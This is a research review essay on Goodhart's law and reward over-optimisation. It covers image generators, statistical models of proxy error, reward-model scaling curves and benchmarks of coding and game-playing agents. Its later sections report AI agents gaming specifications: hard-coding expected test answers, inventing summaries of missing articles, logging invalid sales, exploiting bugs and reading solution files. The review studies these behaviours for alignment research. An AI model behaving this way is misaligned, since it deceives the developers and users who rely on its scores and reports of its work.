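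They then asked 100 people to compare animal pictures that the two methods had optimised for the aesthetic score. People preferred MIRA's pictures 80% of the time, although the other method's pictures had higher scores. When the researchers used a larger generator, a different score and more varied prompts, people preferred MIRA's pictures only 56% of the time. The harm from drifting therefore varies a lot between settings, but because all three things changed at once, we can't tell which of them mattered.

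### A better way to count

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, trained a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on a task that included counting. Instead of asking a model to describe each picture, they used software that detects and counts the objects in it. The reward for counting was

reward = 1 − |number found − number requested| / number requested

If a prompt asks for eight turtles, a picture of six scores 0.75. Writing "eight" on the picture shouldn't raise the score, because the scoring software counts objects and doesn't read text. Training the generator to raise its score increased accuracy from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. In a separate task, where the generator had to write specified words on signs, accuracy rose from 59% to 92%. Image quality hardly changed in either case.

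The better score probably removed the incentive for the turtle trick, but Liu and colleagues also penalised KL divergence from the original model, which the earlier experiment did not. Without the penalty, training could still reach a high reward, but image quality suffered. When they used PickScore as the reward and dropped the penalty, individual pictures remained good but the variety among them collapsed, which a user who saw only one picture could not notice.

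Their evidence on quality also has a weakness because it came from four automatic measures. One was ImageReward, the model that had led Li and colleagues' generator to produce noise. If the training had introduced flaws that such measures miss, the averages might not have shown them.

The problem persists in more recent systems. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) reports that earlier reward-maximising methods for image generators suffer from reward hacking. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained against various scoring models tended to produce images with visible defects. Combining several scores only partly prevented this, whereas adding a small scoring model trained to spot such defects made the images more realistic. Li and colleagues' comparison suggests that scoring models have their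 own individual flaws, but they also share some, and averaging their scores doesn't remove those.

### Scores that are safer to maximise

The static in the earliest experiments depended on classifiers that respond strongly to tiny changes in many pixels. *Adversarial training* makes a classifier less sensitive to these changes. For each training image, a search finds the small change that most increases the classifier's error, and training then adjusts the classifier to give the right answer despite that change. The weighted sum above would do badly on these altered images, because tiny changes to 150,528 values can add up to a large change in its score. To do well, a classifier has to rely on features that only a large, usually visible, change can alter.

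In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) altered rough, blurry images to raise the scores that a robust classifier gave them. The blurs turned into recognisable dogs, birds and other objects without a separate image generator. This is strong evidence that maximising a classifier's score doesn't always produce nonsense. However, each search had to stay within a fixed distance of its starting image, so the experiment doesn't show what an unlimited search would find.

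In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether the remaining weaknesses of adversarially trained image classifiers resemble those of people. They made small changes to photographs and asked people what they saw. Changes designed to mislead ordinary classifiers had little effect on people's answers, but changes of a similar size designed to mislead adversarially trained classifiers often made people report a different kind of object, which the researchers could choose in advance.

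This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a score that tracks what people see, but less so for using human judgement as the final specification. If a slightly altered photograph of a dog can make people report something else, then a search for images that get a particular answer from people can exploit their mistakes too. That matters when people use a picture as evidence of what is really there, though it may not matter when the picture is only meant to look good.

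Natural-looking results are also possible without adversarial training. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) raised the scores given by ordinary CLIP networks, but changed how the search builds an image. Their program adds together layers of increasing detail, from a single block of colour to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusts them all at once. In the coarse layers, each adjustment changes many pixels together, so the haphazard increases and decreases that make up static cancel out, while broad shapes and colours that raise the score remain. The program also scores shifted copies of the image, so a pattern gains little if it works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place.

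The results look much more like real pictures than the patterns that ordinary gradient ascent produces. But the layers don't exclude any image, because the finest one can still set every pixel separately. They only make the search less likely to end at static that gets a very high score. Fort and Whitaker showed that a simple search can find a natural-looking image with a high score, not that the highest-scoring image looks natural. Their experiment undermines the usual prediction about gradient ascent, but it doesn't answer Soares's question about the maximum.

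### Why noise is a misleading example

These experiments support the claim that stronger optimisation can carry results further from what designers intended. With the score held fixed, it eventually made some images worse by the standards of the people who wanted them, even when the score came from human preferences. The experiments provide much less evidence about how often or how soon this happens. Zhai and colleagues used brightness and darkness as stress tests because they make the failure easy to see, but few developers would choose either as the only goal for a real product.

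Over-optimised images can fail in ways other than turning into noise, so a program that checked only for speckle would miss a white square, a misspelt caption or a thousand nearly identical portraits. A white square is in one sense the opposite of noise, since it compresses to almost nothing. To predict the direction of drift, developers need to know what the score leaves out and which mistakes the optimiser can reach.

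Images that collapse into noise also make failure seem easier to catch than it often is. Black and colleagues could stop training in time because they could see the animals in their images disappearing. But nobody can detect a loss of variety from a single portrait, or notice a missing detail in a scene they have never visited.

The image results barely test the difficulty claim, because most of them come from optimising the same generator harder rather than comparing weaker and stronger ones. Flow-GRPO's newer generator did well, but it also had a different kind of score and a penalty for drifting. A proper test would optimise weaker and stronger generators equally hard against the same scoring models, and have people judge the images at each stage.

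## When does optimising a proxy harder reduce what was wanted?

Optimising images for a score often improved them at first and ruined them later, but some scores did much more damage than others. Simple mathematical models help explain the difference. In them, the outcome depends on how large the proxy's errors can get, which outputs those errors favour, and what the proxy leaves out.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

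Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms that people often run together.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise, because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

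*Extremal* failure happens when optimisation reaches conditions unlike those in which the proxy worked. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer track the damage the wind does.

*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by altering them, but this doesn't help the pupils learn.

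*Adversarial* failure involves someone else with different goals. In one story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money.

Best-of-n selection from a fixed model mainly risks the first two, because it only chooses among outputs and doesn't change how they come about.

### Errors that follow a bell curve

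Suppose each output has a true value V, and the proxy adds an error X:

U = V + X

Let V and X each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They are independent, so an output's value gives no information about its error. Best-of-n keeps the output with the highest U.

The best of ten draws from such a bell curve averages 1.54. The proxy varies more than V, with a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score averages √2 × 1.54, or 2.18. Value and error vary equally, so each supplies half of that score on average, which makes the winner's expected value and expected error both 1.09. With 1,000 draws, both rise to 2.29.

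In this model, more optimisation makes the score more misleading but also improves the results, so it doesn't cause divergence. A developer who took the score at face value would overestimate the winner's true value by 1.09 after ten draws and by 2.29 after 1,000, but would still be right to prefer the larger search.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional failure the easiest of the four to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for noise. In this model the correction halves every score, so the same output still ranks first, but its score no longer overstates its expected value. The correction matters more when some scores are noisier than others. In Arbital's example of ten actions, it would discount the five bad actions, because their estimates were very unreliable.

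Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to be correlated with the value while keeping both normal. When the error varies less than the value, they show that the average value of outputs scoring above a high threshold m is close to

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the value, b is the variance of the error, and c is the covariance between them. The quantity a + c is also the covariance between the value and the proxy. If it is positive, a higher threshold gives better results. If it were negative, the proxy would have been misleading from the start. A proxy in this model is therefore either helpful at every level of pressure or harmful at every level, and it can't produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

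### A few enormous errors

Now suppose the proxy scores 99 outputs in 100 exactly right. One in 100 has an error of at least 10, one in 10,000 has an error of at least 100, one in a million has an error of at least 1,000, and so on. The error is still independent of the true value. The table gives the expected true value of the winner.

| Outputs drawn | Perfect proxy | Normal errors | Rare, enormous errors |
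|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | under 0.1 |

With ten draws, the proxy with rare errors does better than the one with normal errors, because most sets of ten contain no rare errors. The rare-error proxy gives its best results at 20 to 25 draws. A set of 1,000 contains about ten enormous errors, and one of those outputs is selected because of its error. Its true value is close to average, no better than a random pick. A developer who compared the two proxies using ten draws would choose the wrong one for a search through 1,000.

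Errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves a general version of this result. It assumes that value and error are independent, that value has a finite average, that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and that extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Under these assumptions, as the threshold for the proxy score rises, the average value of the outputs above it returns to the average for all outputs. If instead the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and value has no upper limit, the average value of those outputs rises without limit.

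The paper is mainly about developers who penalise KL divergence to keep a trained model close to its base distribution. When errors are heavy-tailed, a model's average score can rise enormously while its KL divergence stays small. In the example above, suppose training makes errors over 1,000 appear once in 100 attempts instead of once in a million. This adds at least 10 to the average score and about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. Making errors over a million appear once in 100,000 attempts, instead of once in a trillion, also adds at least 10 to the score, but only 0.00015 nats to the divergence. Nearly all the outputs are the same as before, so their real quality hasn't improved.

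This proves that such models exist but doesn't show that training would find them. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart*, under an ordinary penalty, the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing as the penalty weakened, which might allow real quality to improve. Capping the reward would also rule out the catastrophic case.

### Errors that favour bad outputs

If a proxy's errors are independent of how good an output is, optimising harder can at worst bring results back to average, however large the errors are. Results become worse than average only if the errors favour bad outputs, and then even small errors are enough.

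*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Share of base distribution | Quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correlates strongly with quality across the base distribution (0.88). With best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.74 for a single draw to 0.84 for five, because best-of-n usually picks the good output over the mediocre one. But it also picks the bad output whenever it appears, so average quality is below 0.74 by 19 draws and eventually falls to 0.4.

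Majka and El-Mhamdi define four outcomes according to what happens as the threshold for the proxy score rises:

| Outcome | Proxy's correlation with value among the outputs selected | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Any | Falls to its minimum |

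The model with normally distributed errors is benign. The correlation between proxy and value falls from 0.71 across all outputs to about 0.14 among those with proxy scores above 10, but those high-scoring outputs are excellent. The model with rare, enormous errors is weak.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form uses a value that can't fall below zero and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the value is smaller. In one version, once the threshold is high, each tenfold increase in it cuts the expected value about a hundredfold. The expected value fell faster when they made the error's tail lighter. But lighter tails are safer when the error is independent of the value, so knowing the size of a proxy's errors is not enough to judge it.

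*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses "strong" differently, to mean that the proxy and the value are negatively correlated among the outputs that score highest on the proxy. That can happen even if the average value of those outputs is no lower than normal.

Some proxy errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Other errors do the most harm when optimisation is too weak. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes a bad output whose proxy score is above the model's starting average but below the best output's score. Reinforcement learning can get stuck near the bad output for a while, so in this case the remedy may be more training against the same proxy.

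### Does a stronger search need a more accurate proxy?

The model with normal errors also gives a simple test of the difficulty claim. The calculations here are illustrations, not published results. Let s be the standard deviation of the error. If a perfect proxy would find an output worth m on average, the imperfect proxy finds one worth

m / √(1 + s²)

For the result to stay within 0.1 of what a perfect proxy would achieve, s must be at most 0.38 with ten draws, 0.25 with 1,000, and 0.21 with a million. By this standard, a stronger search needs a more accurate proxy, even though strengthening the search never makes its results worse. Other standards give different answers.

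| Standard for acceptable results | Largest s with 10 draws | Largest s with 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of a perfect proxy | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| At least 95% of what a perfect proxy achieves | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Expected value of at least 1 | 1.17 | 3.08 |

A developer who only needs a good enough output can use a much *worse* proxy if the search is stronger. In this model, the difficulty claim holds only for someone who minds missing out on a fixed amount of value.

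When errors are rare but enormous, the claim holds even by the most lenient standard. With ten draws, the expected value is at least 1 only if such errors affect no more than about 4% of outputs. With 1,000 draws the limit is about 0.12%, so making the search 100 times as large cuts the tolerable error rate more than 30-fold.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much preference data it takes to benefit from more optimisation. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that the average gain can't exceed

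σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons between answers in the training data, and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit on gains. Drawing ten times as many outputs adds about 2.3 nats to K, and raising the other term by 2.3 takes about ten times as many comparisons. Once data sets the limit, a search ten times as large needs at least ten times as much data to raise it.

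This supports the difficulty claim for developers who want to benefit from a stronger search. It doesn't show that searching harder with the same data would leave them worse off, because the upper limit given by the formula levels off rather than falling.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic result. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. With any smaller amount of information, some proxy can still improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This is close to a formal statement of the difficulty claim. But in the model with normal errors, a noisy proxy never causes a catastrophe, so the result must depend on assumptions about which outcomes a capable agent can bring about.

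### Leaving something out

A proxy can also fail when it measures one thing perfectly but ignores another. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give conditions under which an optimiser would push a variable to an extreme just because its goal ignored it, which Carlsmith doubted would happen. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, all of which use up shared resources, and the proxy counts only some of them. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could still trade a little of that attribute for more of one the proxy counts.

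For example, suppose a and b share 100 units of a resource, the true value is √a + √b, and the proxy counts only a. At the start a is 10 and b is 60, so the value is 10.9 and 30 units are unused. An optimiser that uses these first raises a to 40 and the value to 14.1. To raise a further, it has to take units from b. The value rises very slightly until a and b are both 50, then falls to 10.0 when a reaches 100.

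The final loss is small because √b is never less than zero. If the value were ln a + ln b, it would start at 6.4, fall to about 0 when b reached 0.01, and keep falling without limit as b approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually leads to arbitrarily bad results under two conditions. First, pushing any attribute far enough must make the situation either impossible or unacceptable to people. Second, at least one attribute the proxy ignores must be able to fall far enough to cause those results.

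They illustrate this with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. Whichever two of these four goals the proxy included, optimising it eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

This theorem supports both claims. A proxy that counts only a is good enough for an optimiser that stops when the spare resources run out, but an optimiser that goes further needs a proxy that also counts b. The theorem doesn't apply if the optimiser has to leave b alone, in which case it would stop at 14.1. It also doesn't apply if people keep revising the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revisions can guarantee improvement as long as the optimiser doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly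 enough for people to react.

### The curves measured on reward models

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of over-optimisation in 2022, using relatives of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They found that two simple formulas described how R, the improvement in the gold score, changed with d, the square root of the KL divergence.

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

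The constant α describes how much optimisation helps at first, and β describes how quickly the benefit wears off. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

With best-of-n, the gold score falls back to its starting value at four times the KL divergence at which it peaked. If it peaked at 2.5 nats, or 32 draws, it would be back where it started at 10 nats, or about 60,000 draws. With reinforcement learning, the improvement lasts until e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, and its predictions matched the results for 60,000.

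The reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As model size increased, β fell smoothly under both methods, so the benefit of optimisation wore off more slowly. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Making the language model larger hardly moved the peak, though the larger model gained less from optimisation. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger model may be better at imitating good human answers without optimising any harder against the reward model. If so, the experiment varied the model's understanding rather than its search power, which would explain why the larger model didn't need a more accurate proxy.

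Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It worked like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, but so did a formula quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve. The curve's exact shape is therefore less certain than its rise and fall.

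In newer experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score reached with any amount of selection.

This peak rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. M grew 500-fold over the whole range but √(ln M) grew by only 40%, so extra data had rapidly diminishing returns. A formula based on ln M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies when the comparisons contained no random errors.

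### Do real scoring models meet the conditions?

The encouraging results depend on two main assumptions, that the proxy's errors aren't heavy-tailed and that they are independent of quality. The evidence for the first is fairly good, but the second seems to be false.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to interpret, but they didn't clearly show a heavy tail either.

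The researchers also searched for text that the larger model would score unusually highly. The best text they found was so improbable that a language model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from its base distribution. That language model's average score would rise by less than 0.03. In the catastrophic case, by contrast, a tiny KL divergence produces an enormous score.

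These tests can still miss rare errors. Even if none of 16,000 texts has an extreme error, the true rate could be as high as about one in 5,000, and a search through 60,000 outputs would then probably find several. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, because nobody knew the texts' true quality.

Independence is much less plausible. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to prefer length itself and so overrate padded answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* accepts that its independence assumption seems to fail in practice. With independent, normal errors, the gold score would have kept rising along with the proxy, so the fall that Gao and colleagues measured is further evidence that these favourable assumptions don't hold. They attribute most of the fall to extremal failure, in which optimisation produced answers unlike those the reward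 model had learned from.

Quality doesn't quite follow a bell curve either. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four prompts, and each set had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones, but their formula still fitted the results.

Both sets of experiments also used a gold model in place of people, so they leave out the mistakes people make when judging answers. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to *look* as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on such feedback might make the same mistake, and the gold score would then keep rising even though the hand held nothing. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

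## Do more capable AI agents exploit their instructions more?

The language models that Gao and colleagues optimised in 2022 could only write answers for a reward model to score. Today's agents can open files, run programs and often read the tests used to judge their work, so they have many more ways to score well without doing what anyone wanted. Whether more capable agents do this more depends a lot on which of their abilities have improved.

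Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt ran an influential early test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained reinforcement learning agents on flawed rewards and made some more capable than others, for example by using larger networks or training for longer. The more capable agents often earned more reward but did worse at the intended task. In a traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto a busy motorway. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the motorway. The change was abrupt, so tests on smaller networks would have given little warning of it.

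These agents learned about traffic and people only from the reward. Making them more capable increased their search power but hardly improved their understanding. Language models learn a lot about what people want before reward training, so the result might not apply to them.

### Training that rewards results

The clearest evidence about training pressure on language models comes from Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a sales agent is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging sales that don't count. In another, the model has to summarise articles, but one of the files is empty. The grading program checks little more than the format of each answer, so a model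 that invents a summary of the missing article passes. In a third, a customer service model is supposed to send every customer a link for rating it, and the researchers checked whether it withheld the link from angry customers more often than from happy ones.

They then compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics and coding. The second model gamed its instructions more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. These are relative increases, so a rate of 10% would rise to between 13% and 27%. The 32% increase came from a pair whose first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning, which probably narrowed the difference. The next smallest increase was 56%.

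Comparing a model with its own later version rules out many other explanations, such as a difference in size. Zhao and colleagues cite a separate benchmark in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%, so the effect doesn't seem limited to these eight settings.

It is less clear why the training has this effect. The rate of gaming roughly quadrupled in the coding settings but rose by only 43% in the others. Developers use a lot of coding problems in this kind of training, so the models may have carried over behaviour that earned reward there. Anthropic has given this as part of the reason Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that handled only particular test cases, a behaviour its training had rewarded.

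Learning to reason towards a goal may also make a model think more about how it will be scored, even if it never got away with cheating in training. The trained models did mention scoring more often. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations because they had no access to the training of the leading models. Developers can fix the problem by repairing their training tasks if the cause is bad habits, but better tasks will help less if the cause is reasoning itself.

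Some of the increase may come from greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat. Before the extra training, some models couldn't get far enough with the summarising task to cheat at it.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models directly on a flawed reward. They made text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017 in which an agent moves around a grid. Some of the games have both a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track. It gets a reward each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can also collect rewards by stepping back and forth over one tile. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present.

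The four models tested had 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Before training, all four played both games so badly that their visible rewards and hidden scores showed no comparable gap. Training produced one. In Boat Race, the two largest models reached a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score of about zero, because they had settled into stepping back and forth.

This result supports the divergence claim less strongly than it first appears to. A much larger model, which had learned to reason but had no training on this game, completed laps and earned a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. So cheating didn't earn more visible reward than completing laps. The smaller models found the cheat first, training reinforced it, and they never tried anything else. A better search might have found the intended behaviour too, though the reward gave little reason to prefer that behaviour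 to the cheat.

In Absent Supervisor, the hidden score rose with model size, from about zero for the smallest models to about 10 in most runs with 7 billion parameters and about 25 with 14 billion. The visible reward was still about 15 points higher than the hidden score for both larger models. The largest model's runs ended before training had fully settled, but training had apparently brought it closer to the intended behaviour, though not as close as its reward suggested.

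Çağatan and Zhao's prompts also described only the grid and the available moves, not the purpose of each game, so the models had little chance to use what they had learned about human intentions. When the researchers told another model that its aim in Boat Race was to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22 without any training.

### Thinking longer and searching further

Developers can also apply more optimisation after training, by letting a model reason for longer or by prompting it repeatedly to improve its work.

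Longer reasoning had a weak effect on gaming in the eight settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared six models, and all of them gamed their instructions more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

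The mixed results make sense if a model can use extra reasoning either to look for a shortcut or to infer that the user wouldn't want the shortcut it was about to take. More reasoning improves both abilities, so varying the amount of reasoning doesn't show the effect of either one alone.

Repeatedly improving a program is closer to pure search, because the procedure chooses between versions by score alone. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues measured the gap between visible and hidden test scores after every step of three such procedures. AIDE, which selected the fake compiler, explores several lines of development at once. A simpler procedure keeps revising the latest version, and the third retains whichever version has scored best so far.

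None of the procedures eliminated the gap. In the middle half of the runs, the average gap for the coding agents Codex and Claude Code started small and grew later. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded was large throughout and often grew. No procedure was best for every agent. AIDE gave the best hidden test scores with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode, an open-source agent. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points under every procedure.

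The gap can grow even as the program improves. If more search raises a program's visible score from 60% to 95% and its hidden score from 50% to 70%, the gap grows from 10 points to 25. The fake compiler was a clear case of divergence, but the averages show only that searching longer doesn't close the gap. Zhao and colleagues think that more search gives agents more opportunities both to improve a program and to find a version that merely scores well.

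### Stronger models on the same tasks

In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests, which counts against the difficulty claim. All the models came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did much better on the hidden tests. Given the same specification, a stronger model generally gave the developers more of what they wanted.

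Results from another benchmark are less clear. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard programming problems. The agents could read and edit most of the tests, as well as the program that runs them. Nine of the problems had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers, which made a few of these problems nearly impossible to pass honestly.

The agents rarely cheated on sound problems but often did on faulty ones. Codex, running GPT-5, wrote the expected answers into its code for one of the 145 sound problems and four of the nine faulty ones. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so for three sound problems and three faulty ones. It also gave partial solutions to about a fifth of the sound problems, such as code that worked out small cases and guessed the rest. Gabor and colleagues counted these partial solutions separately because they could be honest attempts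 by an agent that was stuck.

They then ran a wider range of models in a simpler, standard setup. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. But this trend covers only a handful of models, and it starts with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated unusually often. Across all developers, the researchers found no significant trend over time.

One benchmark can also reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 3.7 stood out for cheating on EvilGenie's sound problems, but it was one of the two models that gamed least in the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built.

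Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found similar inconsistency within a single benchmark. They had language models play text games such as Wordle, with access to simulated files in which the researchers had planted opportunities to cheat. These included a file containing the solution, a bug in the game's code and, in two-player games, the opponent's instructions. Software could then record exactly when a model took one of these opportunities.

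The tendency to cheat may not be a single trait that rises or falls as models improve. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of its runs. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

Roth and colleagues also report how often each model won when it didn't cheat, which is a rough measure of ability. Across their 12 models, the correlation between this win rate and the rate of cheating is only about 0.3, and it falls to about 0.1 without the weakest model, Gemma 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won most often without cheating and was among the models that cheated least. The comparison isn't quite fair, because if a model cheats in its hardest games, its win rate without cheating is based on easier ones. Still, these results don't suggest that cheating rises steadily with ability.

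### Harder tasks

Task difficulty had a more consistent effect. Roth and colleagues made their puzzles harder in five stages, by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. For most models and games, the rate of cheating rose with each stage. They ran only ten games for each combination, so the individual rates are imprecise, but the pattern appeared in models from different developers.

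SpecBench's tasks ranged from a program of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The worst-case gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The gap never exceeded 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 points for some over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap, since some small programs had many awkward interactions and some large ones divided easily into parts.

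These findings help to explain why stronger models can look better on one benchmark and worse on another. Suppose an agent cheats only when it can't solve a task honestly, and a stronger agent is better both at solving tasks and at finding ways to cheat:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solves a benchmark task honestly | 40% | 90% |
| Cheats when it can't | 10% | 30% |
| Overall cheating rate on the benchmark | 6% | 3% |
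| Cheating rate on impossible tasks | 10% | 30% |

In these invented numbers, the stronger agent cheats half as often on ordinary tasks but three times as often on impossible ones. The pattern resembles the published results. Anthropic's later models cheated less on EvilGenie, and stronger models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench.

People give a better agent harder work, though. If users gave the stronger agent tasks hard enough that it too could solve only 40% of them honestly, it would cheat on 18% of them. Gabor and colleagues also found a downward trend in cheating, but they say they can't rule out that it has moved to harder problems than the ones in their benchmark.

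Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to start cheating. If it has a 1% chance of taking a shortcut at each step, it has a 63% chance of taking at least one in 100 steps. One shortcut can lead to more. Roth and colleagues had models play runs of ten Wordle games in which they could remember earlier games. A model often played honestly for several games before it first cheated, but then almost always cheated again. If error-incoherence were high, we would expect the cheating to be scattered more randomly across the games.

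### What the tests count as cheating

The SpecBench gap counts ordinary bugs as well as gaming. Zhao and colleagues call any gap reward hacking, even when an agent has only failed to make two features work together. Their finding that weaker models "hack" more may therefore mostly reflect that weaker models write worse programs.

One of Zhao and colleagues' own experiments supports this reading. They added tests of combined features to the visible suite, so that agents could see what they had been getting wrong. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of the combinations were too hard for the agents. If so, the gap on those tasks was due to the agents' limited ability rather than to the tests.

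Their measure of capability is also crude, because they rank models by general knowledge (MMLU scores) when the relevant skill is designing large programs. All four researchers work for Weco AI, and three of them helped create AIDE, so they have a commercial interest in how people see coding agents. The results don't obviously make AIDE look good, but an independent team should repeat the comparison.

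Tests that look for deliberate cheating have the opposite problem, because they tend to be artificial. Roth and colleagues count a model as cheating if it opens the solution file, whether or not it uses what it finds, so a curious model exploring its surroundings would look the same as a dishonest one. Models may also recognise an artificial test and behave differently from how they would at work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but models don't necessarily write down everything they notice, and developers often provide only a summary of a model's reasoning.

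It is also hard to tell whether a model has ignored its instructions or misread them. Researchers can check this by making the instructions explicit. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models exactly which exploit to avoid, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had rarely gamed in the first place. Gaming almost disappeared in the sales setting but fell only a little in the coding settings. Roth and colleagues also found that banning hacking reduced cheating without ending it. So some of the gaming probably came from unclear instructions, and clearer ones would fix it, but the rest persisted when the models had no obvious reason to misunderstand.

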